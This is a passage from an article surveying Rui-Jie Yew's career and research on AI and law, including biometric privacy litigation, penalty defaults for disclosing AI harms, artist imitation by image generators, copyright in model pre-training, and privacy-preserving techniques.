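# Rui-Jie Yew: career and research on AI and law

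## Education and first research, 2017–2021

Rui-Jie Yew is a computer scientist who studies how law shapes the design of AI systems and how companies design systems in response to law. According to her CV, she earned a joint bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics in California (2017–2021) and a master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2021–2023), and has been pursuing a doctorate in computer science at Brown University since 2023. In *Brown CS And CNTR PhD Student Rui-Jie Yew And Collaborators*, a university profile by Stuart-Cunningham (2024), Yew says her work is driven by wanting to know how companies use the gaps between law and technology, which people tend to describe as natural, to cut their legal costs and get ahead of competitors.

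Yew's website lists seven full conference papers through 2025, five of which appeared at three venues. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) brings together researchers and practitioners who study how computing systems treat people. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) draws lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. The Symposium on Computer Science and Law (CS&Law) has the narrowest scope and covers work that needs both fields. Computer scientists publish much of their research through conferences like these, where referees review whole papers before publication. A legal argument published there reaches the people who build the systems, and referees who know the technology can check its technical claims. Yew gave her own reason in an interview with MIT's Technology and Policy Program, saying she hoped to draw attention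 to "the unexpected ways in which regulation is already shaping technology development".

### Degree and internships

Yew earned her degree jointly at Harvey Mudd College and Scripps College, which are neighbours in Claremont, California, and graduated summa cum laude. In 2019 she joined the visualization team of a project in Harvey Mudd's engineering clinic, where students work on a problem for an outside sponsor. The sponsors of her project were Google and Measurement Lab, an open project that collects data on internet performance.

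The following year she was an engineering intern on Google's anonymization team, which seems to be the job that turned her towards policy. She told MIT TPP that during a software internship in privacy she had grown curious about the policy motives behind anonymization techniques and libraries for differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to statistics so that the result barely depends on any one person's record. The interview does not name the employer, but the Google internship is the only job on her CV that fits. She said she chose the MIT program to learn how policy and law influence the technical problems that private organizations take on.

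In 2021 Yew was a research intern on the AI ethics team at Sony AI. Her mentor was Alice Xiang, who had written about the conflict between privacy and fairness in computer vision. The internship led to Yew's first paper on law.

### A logic of ethical dilemmas

Yew began her first paper, in mathematical logic, as an undergraduate. She wrote it with Pavel Naumov, who was then at King's College in Pennsylvania. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2019), they set out to define what it means for an agent to face a dilemma. AAAI, a large general conference on AI, published the paper in 2021.

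Naumov and Yew want a definition of a dilemma that covers the first of two games but not the second. In the first game, an agent has two actions, Left, which kills Alice, and Right, which kills Bob, so it must knowingly choose a victim. The second game adds a third action, Neutral, after which one of the two still dies but the agent does not settle which. The agent can therefore avoid choosing the victim, even though it cannot prevent a death.

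Their definition has two conditions. An agent $a$ faces a dilemma among a set of statements $X$ if

1. every action open to the agent guarantees some particular statement in $X$, meaning that the statement is true in every outcome the action can lead to, and
2. no smaller nonempty set of statements taken from $X$ would do the same job.

The second condition excludes irrelevant alternatives. Here $p$ means "Alice dies" and $q$ means "Bob dies". In the two-action game, Left guarantees $p$, Right guarantees $q$, and neither statement alone covers both actions, so the agent faces the dilemma $[a : p, q]$. In the three-action game, Neutral guarantees "$p$ or $q$" but neither $p$ nor $q$ separately, so the first condition fails. The same definition works for a coalition of agents if "action" is replaced with "joint action".

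Some consequences are a little odd. An action that ends the game offers no escape from a dilemma, because it has no outcomes and so trivially guarantees everything. A coin toss does offer an escape. Ignorance does too in the version for games with imperfect information, where an agent who cannot tell which lever kills whom faces no dilemma. This makes sense if the aim is to capture the conscious choice of a victim, as Naumov and Yew say it is, though a person who tosses the coin has still accepted that somebody will die.

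The model also lets each agent limit the sacrifice it will bear, so that it considers only actions within that limit. If a car must choose among four actions certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, the sacrifice for each action is the number of deaths above the unavoidable minimum: 0, 4, 0 and 2. A limit of zero leaves the two actions that kill five. Naumov and Yew point out that such a limit can represent a law or a company policy, and they give the example of a German rule that a self-driving car must damage property rather than kill a person. This is the only part of the paper that relates to Yew's later subject, AI and law, because a legal rule changes the options a machine chooses from.

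Naumov and Yew also prove that a dilemma cannot be defined in terms of blame. On a standard philosophical account, an agent is to blame for something if it happened and the agent could have prevented it. By this definition, blame is the same in both games. If Alice dies, the agent is to blame for her death, because Right would have saved her, but nobody is to blame for the fact that one of the two died, because no action could have prevented that. Adding Neutral does not change this. Anything that Neutral is sure to prevent must be false whether Alice or Bob dies, so Left was already sure to prevent it. Naumov and Yew extend this reasoning to every formula in the language of blame, however deeply nested, and show that none can distinguish the two games, as the dilemma formula does.

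The main technical result is a set of axioms and inference rules for reasoning about dilemmas in games where agents know the state they are in. The system is sound, so whatever it proves is true in every game, and complete, so whatever follows from a set of assumptions in every game has a proof. The central axiom is about combining dilemmas. For example, if each of an agent's actions settles who dies, and each also settles whether the car survives, then each action settles both together. Some of these combinations may never occur, so they need not form a dilemma in the strict sense. The axiom therefore uses a weaker notion that drops the second condition. The logic can be used to prove that a dilemma exists and to derive what follows from it, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do.

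### The Illinois biometric privacy law

At Sony AI, Yew moved from studying rules inside a model to studying the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, which companies were paying large sums for violating. In *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies*, Yew and Xiang (2022) examined how courts had applied BIPA to software that processes faces. Yew did part of the work as an intern and presented it at FAccT in 2022.

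The act protects "biometric identifiers", which the Illinois General Assembly defines in *740 ILCS 14/10* as retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry", but not photographs. A company that holds this data must publish a schedule for keeping and destroying it, and must destroy it once the original purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Before collecting the data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release. The act also restricts profiting from the data. Individuals can sue, and at the time Yew and Xiang knew of no other American biometric law that let them sue over processing without consent. Facebook settled for $650 million and TikTok for $92 million. Most defendants settled before any judge had to decide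 what a "scan of face geometry" means technically, so Yew and Xiang had to reason from about ten cases, several still at an early stage.

A face-processing system works in steps, and many products use only some of them:

1. A neural network searches the image for faces and draws a box around each one.
2. Software marks facial landmarks, which are points on features such as the eyes, nose and lips. Some systems use five points and others more than 90.
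3. The system uses the landmarks to line the face up, then turns it into a face template, or faceprint: a list of numbers that stays much the same across pictures of one person and differs between people. Apple's Photos app uses 128 numbers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*.
4. The system compares templates. Comparison with a named template identifies or verifies a person. Comparison among unnamed ones only groups the pictures, as the plaintiffs in FindLaw's *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* alleged that Samsung's gallery app does when it stacks photographs of the same face.

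A face filter can stop at landmarks. Blurring a face needs little more than the box.

The phrase "scan of face geometry" does not mention any of these steps. Yew and Xiang found that courts had treated landmarks and templates alike, though a template can identify a person and five points usually cannot. Courts gave this difference little weight until 2024, when the Ninth Circuit held in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that the act does not cover face signatures that cannot identify anyone. Yew and Xiang's best example of the resulting problems is ImageNet, a large collection of pictures used to train object-recognition software. Its curators wanted to blur faces to protect the people shown, and they located the faces with an Amazon tool that looks for eyes, nose and mouth and by default returns their positions. If those positions count as a scan of face geometry, a company that blurs faces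 needs written consent from everyone pictured, while a company that publishes the same photographs unblurred needs none, because photographs are exempt. Yew and Xiang present this as the law "taken to the extreme" and cite no lawsuit over blurring, but the reading follows from the act's text, and a cautious legal department could well act on it.

Engineers and courts also disagreed about possession. Engineers generally regard data that never leaves a phone as better protected, and Apple argued in *Hazlitt v. Apple* that it did not possess the face templates that its Photos app made and kept on users' devices. In 2021 a federal district court in Illinois let the claim go ahead. The court reasoned that possession means control, and the plaintiffs had alleged that users could not turn off the face grouping or remove the album it produced. Yew and Xiang concluded that a company that processes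 data locally still has duties when users have no say in the processing. The ruling was weak support for that conclusion because it dealt only with what the plaintiffs had alleged. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, declined to follow *Hazlitt*. It held in the Samsung case that possession requires some control over the face data itself, beyond supplying the software that makes it. That September, a district judge nonetheless let a suit over Apple's Photos app proceed because, as Rijo reports, Apple can lock, move or delete the encrypted data that it syncs to its servers.

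Since the Samsung ruling, a company that processes data on the user's device has a good defence, provided it really does give up access to the data. Yew and Xiang had expected this design to give a company little protection. *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, recommends designs in which the data stays on the device and the company cannot access, change or use it. Yew and Xiang's related claim, that the law treats the power consumed by processing on a phone as an economic harm, was always weaker. The case they discuss is a complaint against TikTok that ended in a settlement, and they acknowledge the view that plaintiffs raise battery drain mainly because courts recognise financial losses more readily than lost privacy.

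Consent causes a different problem, because computer vision researchers have long treated public photographs as free to use. In response to evidence that face software worked worst for women with darker skin, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of a million faces from Flickr photographs under Creative Commons licences. People in the pictures sued IBM, and then sued Microsoft and Amazon for using the dataset. The companies argued that they had no relationship with the people shown and so owed them no notice. The court in the Microsoft and Amazon cases disagreed, holding that the act requires consent however a company gets the data. Yew and Xiang do not dispute the principle, but they ask how anyone could get consent from a million strangers. A company whose users upload pictures can ask for consent in its terms of service, so the rule may favour large platforms and make it harder for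 others to build datasets diverse enough to reduce bias.

The same two lawsuits exposed a gap in the profit clause. Microsoft and Amazon had probably both used the faces as training data, yet the court dismissed the profit claim against Microsoft and upheld the one against Amazon. The court looked for signs that a product passed the plaintiffs' biometric data on to customers, and it found them in Amazon's case because it considered the data to be built into the product. Yew and Xiang object that this test covers only the finished product. A company can gain a great deal from training on a face without passing it on to customers, and the test gives the company little reason to care where its training data came from. They want courts to take into account what the data contributes during development. This is their most persuasive recommendation, because both companies had got their data from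 a third company, which shows that there was a market in training faces.

Yew and Xiang also criticized the act for ignoring what the data is used for. TikTok used facial landmarks to place stickers and, according to the complaint, to sort users by demographic group. The second use is much more intrusive, but the act imposes the same duties for both. They preferred the approach of the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, under which duties depend on how a system is used.

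For most companies, the simplest response to Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) was to withhold products or features from the state. Google switched off a selfie feature of its Arts & Culture app in Illinois, and its Nest cameras do not recognise familiar faces there. Sony, which employed Xiang and, for part of the work, Yew, does not sell its robot dog Aibo in the state. Yew and Xiang concluded that the act had mostly led companies to withhold features and had not given them a clear way to build better ones. A 2024 amendment has since reduced companies' potential damages by allowing one recovery per person instead of one per scan, and the Seventh Circuit applied it to pending cases in April 2026, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

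As a remedy, Yew and Xiang suggested that lawmakers reward privacy-preserving techniques. They pointed to European data protection law, which exempts anonymized data, and credited it with prompting companies to invest in anonymization. But in the same paper they also warned, citing the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, that companies generally adopt such techniques to reach data they could not otherwise use, and seldom to protect data they already hold. If that is right, exempting anonymized data could lead companies to collect more of it, and Yew and Xiang did not say how lawmakers should prevent this.

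## At MIT: disclosure of harm and imitation of artists, 2021–2023

Yew moved to MIT in 2021 for the Technology and Policy Program, a master's course that teaches policy to students with technical training. She was a research assistant in the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which her adviser, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, runs at MIT's computer science laboratory. Hadfield-Menell describes alignment as developing methods to make AI systems act in line with the goals and values of their users and of society.

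The Algorithmic Alignment Group lists incentives and policy among its subjects, along with more technical work such as value learning, in which a system works out what people want from what they do or say. *Get It in Writing*, a 2022 paper from the group, studies formal contracts between learning agents that would otherwise pursue their own rewards even if that left everyone worse off. A 2023 paper is about recommending things to users who behave strategically. Yew was similarly asking which legal rules would give companies an incentive to look for the harm their systems might do.

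In 2022 she was a research intern in the Center for Trustworthy and Responsible AI at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Reva Schwartz and Mark Latonero mentored her. NIST was then drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice. They cite a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though many tugboats had none. By the same logic, a plaintiff could use NIST's framework as evidence against a company that ignored it.

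Yew also co-chaired MIT's AI Ethics and Policy Group in 2022 and helped organize its activities.

### A penalty for undisclosed harm

A company that builds an AI system usually knows far more about its faults than a regulator does, because it can test the system and read its logs. Because of this gap, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) urge developers of the most advanced systems to report safety information to governments and others. The people harmed by a system know least. They may not realize that AI was involved, and if they do, they may be unable to prove it, according to *liability rules and standards*, part of a report by NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy.

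Liability law can widen the gap. *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (2022) explains that when courts decide who is responsible for a harm, they ask whether the producer could have anticipated it. A company that never looks for a harm creates no test results for a plaintiff to find. It may still lose, since courts consider what it could have known, but worrying test results would make the plaintiff's case much easier.

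Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2022) addressed this problem in *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation for AI Systems*. Yew told MIT TPP that the research was about giving private companies incentives "to research and disclose potential harms". Researching harms matters as much as disclosing them, because a company can only disclose what it has found out.

The idea of a penalty default comes from contract law, where a default rule fills a gap in a contract unless the parties agree otherwise. Lawmakers often choose the rule most parties would have wanted, but in 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out that it can make sense to choose one the better-informed party dislikes, because that party then has to reveal what it knows to escape the rule.

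Their standard example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A carrier was late delivering a broken mill shaft for repair, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier could not have been expected to foresee them. Under this rule, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has a reason to tell the carrier beforehand. The carrier can then take more care or charge for the extra risk.

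With AI, the company is the party that has to be made to talk. The general theory suggests a rule that would work roughly like this:

1. Lawmakers set a harsh consequence for harm that a company did not disclose, such as damages worth several times the loss. They set a milder one for harm that it did disclose.
2. Before releasing a system, the company looks for possible harms, since overlooking one could be expensive.
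3. It compares the expected cost of staying silent with the cost of disclosing the harm and reducing the risk.
4. If it discloses, it gets the milder treatment, perhaps on condition that it fixes the problem.
5. The regulator and other companies learn about the harm. It is now easier to foresee, so the next company to cause it has a weaker excuse.

This stretches the original idea somewhat. The mill owner and the carrier could bargain over the price once they both knew the facts, but people harmed by an AI system may have no contract with its maker and no chance to refuse the risk, so a regulator has to act for them. Disclosure alone does little for a job applicant rejected by a faulty system, which is why the mitigation in the paper's title matters.

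An example with invented numbers shows when disclosure pays. Suppose a company's tests find a 10% chance that its system will cause $10 million of harm. A fix costs $0.5 million and cuts the chance to 2%. If the company says nothing, victims have a 40% chance of proving their case. If it discloses the problem, they can always prove it, but the company pays only ordinary damages. Its expected costs, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

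| Damages for undisclosed harm | Stay silent | Fix quietly | Disclose and fix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary ($10 million) | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Double ($20 million) | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triple ($30 million) | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Doing nothing costs the company 10% × 40% × the damages. A quiet fix costs $0.5 million plus 2% × 40% × the damages, and disclosure costs $0.5 million plus 2% × $10 million. The fix is always worth making for society, because it prevents $0.8 million of expected harm for $0.5 million. But under ordinary damages, the company's cheapest option is to do nothing. Under double damages, the cheapest option is to fix the system without telling anyone, so other companies can go on making the same mistake. Disclosure is the cheapest option only under triple damages, and by a small margin.

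Small changes in these assumptions would reverse that result. If disclosure also cost the company $0.1 million in lost sales, it would go back to fixing the problem quietly. If victims' chance of proving an undisclosed harm were 20% instead of 40%, silence would cost $0.6 million even with triple damages, and would again be the cheapest option. This is a serious limit for AI, because victims often cannot trace the harms that most need disclosure. A penalty default looks most promising for harms that will eventually be discovered, and weakest for harms such as a small bias spread over thousands of loan decisions.

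Raising the penalty may not help either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, an article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, models the seller of an asset who must pay damages for hiding an estimate of its value. In the model, the seller discloses less often as the damages increase, plausibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset sold without disclosure. This effect should be weaker when an AI system harms bystanders who bought nothing, but it could arise when a business buys an AI tool and can sue the supplier.

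If the penalty covers only known harms, a company can avoid it by not testing. If it covers every harm, the company pays even for those no reasonable test would have found. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee studies strict liability (liability without fault) for harm that nobody can know about until some consumers have suffered it. In Lee's model, the seller has reason to test too much in secret, so that it can fix or drop a bad product before the public notices, but also reason to test too little, in case a whistleblower leaks a bad result. Both distortions would make a penalty default less effective, because it depends on companies testing their products and disclosing the results.

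The theory has critics even in contract law. Adler's *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (1999) set out to challenge and refine what had become the accepted view of penalty defaults. One difficulty in the mill case is that the carrier may charge more to a customer who admits to having a lot at stake, so the customer may prefer to keep quiet and take the chance. An AI company that discloses a possible harm likewise invites questions from regulators, customers and plaintiffs' lawyers. Alternatively, a company might list every harm it can imagine to be safe, making the important ones hard to find. Someone would have to judge whether a disclosure was specific enough to earn the milder treatment.

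Yew and Hadfield-Menell's paper was one of the lightning talks at AIES in Oxford on 2 August 2022. In the programme, it came directly after a paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues on third-party audits, which address the same information gap by having outsiders investigate. Audits could complement disclosure because auditors would raise the chance that an undisclosed harm comes to light. In the example above, whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on that chance.

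The EU has since taken a more direct approach, with an AI Act that requires companies providing the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees those models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that this duty depends on a single definition and that its scope is uncertain. A penalty default would leave more of the search for harms to the company and apply before anything had gone wrong, though lawmakers would still have to define which harms count.

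Kierans and colleagues suggest that rewarding AI companies with a cap on liability, instead of penalizing them, could encourage them to adopt rigorous safety standards and documentation. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. A reward has an advantage for very large harms, since threatening a company with damages beyond everything it owns adds nothing to its incentives. But a cap leaves victims uncompensated for losses above it, and Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it does not limit the harm itself.

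### The thesis and recommendation interfaces

Yew brought her legal work together in her thesis for the Master of Science in Technology and Policy, *A Systems-Level Analysis of Algorithmic Regulation*, which she completed in June 2023. She begins by observing that people use algorithmic tools in the name of regulatory values while regulation lags behind the effects of algorithms. Part I covers laws that fit badly with the systems they apply to and proposes ways to improve the fit. Part II is about designing regulation that gives companies a reason to make harm more foreseeable.

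The two parts correspond closely to her papers on the Illinois biometric law and on penalty defaults. The second part addresses a problem raised in the first. Lawmakers who cannot predict how a technology will develop can still write rules that get its developers to disclose information. Yew argues that the problems and solutions she identifies apply to algorithmic regulation as a whole. The problems probably do, but a remedy based on penalties requires someone to detect harms and attribute them, and how easily this can be done varies a great deal between uses of AI.

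Her interest in what companies reveal also led to a workshop paper on recommendation platforms, *Policy Paths Toward an Understanding of AI Interfaces*, with Taylor Lynn Curtis, Mackenzie Leake, Chara Podimata and Hadfield-Menell. They prepared it for a 2023 workshop at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, on designing technology and policy together. Users see a recommendation algorithm mostly through its interface. Platforms also use the interface to collect clicks and other signals that shape later recommendations, so a rule about buttons and labels can affect the algorithm too. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) note that the cues social media platforms give about their algorithms differ from site to site and can be hard to find, which makes the platforms difficult to compare.

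### Imitating human artists

In 2023 Yew and seven colleagues, led by Stephen Casper and Zifan Guo, studied whether an image generator could imitate particular artists. Image generators learn from large collections of captioned pictures, including copyrighted ones, and legal scholars had mostly asked whether companies could lawfully use those pictures for training. In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) proposed that assessments of liability should also consider what the finished model can do, because developers often train a system in several stages, which makes it hard to connect a given picture in the training data to the final product.

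They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. They chose 70 living artists who published or sold their work, were on digital art platforms and had more than 100 images in the model's training data. They then prompted the model with "Artwork from" followed by each artist's name.

They scored the results with CLIP, a model trained to turn pictures and text into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar numbers. They used it to find which of 73 labels was closest to each generated picture. The labels were the prompts for the 70 artists and three general ones, "Artwork", "Digital Artwork" and "Artwork from the public domain". The general labels were for pictures that looked like art but not like any particular artist's work.

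Casper and colleagues ran the test ten times. On average, CLIP identified the right artist for 81.0% of the pictures, and for 69 of the 70 artists it chose the right name more often than any other label. Random guessing would be right 1.4% of the time. When the researchers replaced the artists' names with 70 randomly generated ones, CLIP matched only six, or 8.6%. This result makes it unlikely that CLIP was merely matching pictures to names through general associations, such as nationality.

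They also repeated the test with the 250 artists who had the most images in the dataset and got almost the same accuracy, 81.2%. They took this as evidence that their 70 artists were not unusually easy to recognize. But the artists in both groups had many images in the training data, so the result may not hold for artists with only a few images online.

A second experiment compared the imitations with real art. For each artist, the researchers took the top result of a Google image search and used CLIP to measure how close it was to ten imitations of that artist and to 690 imitations of the others. The real picture was significantly closer to the artist's own imitations in 63 of 70 cases, even after a correction for running 70 tests. But when they assigned the real pictures to artists at random, an average of 16 in 70 still passed, though almost none should have after such a strict correction.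 One likely explanation is that ten pictures from the same prompt resemble one another, so a real picture that is close to one is close to them all. The gap between 63 and 16 is still large, but the individual significance tests are less reliable than the comparison with the random assignments.

Another weakness is that the study relied on CLIP and had no human judges. Casper and colleagues explain that developers train modern image generators with CLIP-style encoders, so the generator may be good at producing the features that CLIP detects. A person might see less of a resemblance, or a different one.

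The study has limited use as evidence of infringement. American copyright law protects particular works but lets artists borrow one another's styles. Casper and colleagues cite *Newton v. Diamond*, a 2004 Ninth Circuit decision under which infringement depends on how significant the copied portion is to the plaintiff's work as a whole. Their first test involves no particular work, and their second uses one picture per artist without looking for a copied portion. A model could therefore score perfectly without reproducing any part of a painting, while a model that reproduced one painting exactly could still score badly. The researchers say they do not aim to automate findings of infringement. Their results could still help a court settle a factual dispute, for instance if a company denied that its model could imitate a living artist on request.

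The accuracy figure is for a model that is now several generations old. Companies have also added more controls between the user and the model. For example, OpenAI designed DALL-E 3, released later in 2023, to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Running the same prompts on such a product would test its filters as well as the model's ability. Measurement methods have also advanced. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) includes a test in which 30 people matched artistic styles, to compare human performance with that of machine learning models.

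The artist study won a spotlight award in 2023 at the first workshop on generative AI and law, held at ICML, a major machine learning conference. An early version of Yew's paper on copyright and pre-training, which she developed further at Brown, also won a spotlight award there.

Showing that a model can imitate an artist does not show which training pictures gave it that ability. Yew worked on this question with David Gifford and Zheng Dai, a co-author of the artist study, in *Where did you learn that?*, a paper for a workshop on regulatable machine learning at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Dai and Gifford, 2023) describes a method that uses groups of models, or ensembles. Each model in the group trains on a different, carefully chosen part of the data. To find out how much a picture matters, Dai and Gifford can remove the influence of the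 models that saw it and check how the output changes, without training a new model for every picture. This gets closer to cause and effect than a similarity score does, but a developer has to plan for it before training, so it cannot trace the sources of an existing ordinary model.

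## At Brown: copyright and data protection, 2023–2025

Yew began her doctorate in 2023 under Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who studies fairness in algorithms. In 2021 and 2022 he served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles for automated systems. He directs Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR), where Yew does her research. According to her website, she started the center's Tech and Society Seminar in 2024.

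In an article by CNTR (2024), Yew said that people who make laws and build systems need an "adversarial mindset" and should ask, "What is the least-cost path of compliance?" She asks this question about companies that build AI in her papers on copyright and data protection.

### Copyright and pre-training

Yew's study at MIT had measured whether a model could imitate artists. Her next copyright paper was about who would be liable if it did. American law lets people copy a work without permission if the copying is fair use. Courts decide this by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", which roughly means that its purpose differs from the original's.

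Legal scholars had proposed tests for the legality of AI training that depend largely on what the finished system does. Under these tests, training a system to sort songs by genre would probably be lawful, while training one to write songs might not be. Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Break It Till You Make It*, pointed out that the tests assume a close connection between training and use. Developers now usually pre-train a model on broad data and leave its later uses open. Another company may then fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task). The same pre-trained music model can sort songs or complete melodies.

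They follow Ariana Grande's song "Thank U, Next" through such a process:

1. Company A pre-trains a model on a large collection of recordings that includes Grande's. The model turns each song into a list of numbers that represents its musical features.
2. Company B adds a layer that generates music. It fine-tunes this layer on a small set of good and bad melody completions, all in the public domain.
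3. The finished system completes a melody in a way that closely resembles "Thank U, Next", and the result goes viral.

If one company had done all this, Yew and Hadfield-Menell think a court could well find that it had infringed Grande's copyright. Dividing the work changes neither the system nor the song, but it gives each company a defence. Company A's stage is the only one that uses copyrighted music, and it is also the easiest to defend. The company can say that it only made a numerical description of music in general. Company B can say that it never used Grande's recordings, and perhaps that nobody there has heard them.

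These defences may be weaker than they look. Copyright infringement does not require intent, and in 1976 a federal court held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying "He's So Fine". A court could similarly find that Company B copied Grande's melody through Company A's model. Company A also faces a legal problem because it had to copy the recordings to train on them. The paper *Position* (2026) treats unauthorized training as infringement, whatever the developer does afterwards. If courts agreed, Company A would need a licence or a successful fair use defence even if it never released a product.

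Yew developed the argument alone in *Break It 'Til You Make It* (2024), a CS&Law paper on indirect liability, which applies to those who help others infringe. She used the history of earlier technologies, including file sharing, to consider what AI companies might do. Napster kept a central index of the songs its users shared, and lost in court in 2001. Later networks did without such an index, but the Supreme Court still ruled against one of them, Grokster, in 2005 because it had encouraged infringement. After each ruling, designers had a new structure to avoid. Copyright owners should be in a stronger position with AI, because developers need copyrighted works to train their models, whereas file-sharing companies did not need anyone's songs to build their software.

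A developer also has a reason not to record whose works are in its dataset, because evidence that it had access to a song helps a plaintiff prove copying. It can pay someone else to collect and label the data, which keeps potentially damaging information out of its own files. At MIT, Yew had studied a similar problem, in which a company could reduce its liability by not looking for harm.

As a remedy, Yew and Hadfield-Menell proposed that developers of general-purpose models owe authors a duty of care. Developers would have to monitor training, including which parts of an author's expression a model might capture, and evaluate how later uses could harm the author's market. Courts could consider this conduct when deciding fair use or indirect liability, and could expect less of public-interest researchers than of companies. The proposal gives Company A a reason to ask what Company B is doing,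 but Yew and Hadfield-Menell don't explain how much monitoring would be enough or what Company A should do about a model that anyone can download and adapt.

Yew and Hadfield-Menell also doubted that copyright could give artists everything they might want. An image classifier depends on other people's pictures but may never reproduce any of the expression in them, so copyright may offer those people nothing. They suggested that competition law might suit such cases better.

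### What the courts have decided

American courts have since accepted much of the case for general-purpose training. In 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's use of books to train their models was fair use. Crowell & Moring's *AI companies prevail in path breaking decisions on fair use* explains that the judges reasoned differently and added significant caveats. According to *Training on Trial* (2026), the judge in Anthropic's case found that the company's use of pirated books was infringing, which led to one of the largest copyright settlements in American history. The judge in Meta's case did not treat piracy as decisive, but he was more open to the argument that AI output could dilute the market for human work. By February 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation*, judges were moving towards a consensus that training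 a general-purpose model is highly transformative.

This supports Yew's prediction that pre-training would be the easiest stage to defend. It does not confirm her concern about divided development, since both cases were about companies training their own models.

In the first appeals court ruling on AI training, by contrast, the Third Circuit rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defence in September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. A contractor it hired to write training questions based many of them on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. ROSS's users never saw the headnotes, only passages from public court opinions. The court judged the copying by its final purpose rather than by this intermediate step (Brinsa,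 *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026). Both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the court called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". On appeal, ROSS did not dispute that it was responsible for the contractor's copying.

The court's approach would make it harder to escape liability by adding steps between a work and a product. But ROSS had commissioned its training material for a single product meant to replace Westlaw. Company A has no particular product in mind, so a court looking for its final purpose might find none or thousands. The Third Circuit also stressed that the ROSS case did not involve generative AI, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other litigants to test how far the court's reasoning reaches. The litigation against OpenAI in New York could be one such test. The Copyright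 Alliance (2026) filed a brief there supporting the copyright owners as the parties argued over fair use that October.

Indirect liability, the main subject of Yew's 2024 paper, may have become a weaker threat to developers. The Supreme Court narrowed it in a 2026 case about the internet provider Cox, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *Art & Culture Law* (2026). Anderson, writing in a New York University law journal, argues that an older Supreme Court rule may protect a model's developer only if the developer has no continuing relationship with users and does nothing else to suggest that it wants them to infringe. A developer that releases a model and has no further involvement with it could then be safer than one that keeps updating it, even if the updates would prevent infringement, which is the sort of perverse incentive Yew had warned about.

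### Privacy techniques and surveillance

Data protection law can also reward companies for arranging their work so that its rules do not apply. Most such laws cover personal data, which is roughly data that identifies or could identify someone. The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, imposes lighter duties for data with names and other direct identifiers replaced, and exempts anonymous data. In her paper on the Illinois biometric law, Yew had warned that companies often adopt privacy-preserving techniques to gain access to new data. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian took up that warning in *You Still See Me* (2024), arguing that companies can use these techniques to learn more about people while remaining outside the law's scope.

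They criticize the law rather than the technology, and assume throughout that the techniques work as intended. Lucy Qin had designed and deployed cryptographic systems of this kind, and Yew had written code for open-source differential privacy libraries.

Private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other their full lists. In one common version, each company turns a customer's email address into a number $x$ and scrambles it by raising it to a secret power, in a form of arithmetic that makes the step hard to reverse. The other company then applies its own secret power. The order makes no difference, because

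$$(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a,$$

so a customer on both lists ends up with the same code on each. The companies can match these codes while the other addresses stay hidden. Related methods can then calculate, for example, how much people who saw an advertisement spent in a shop.

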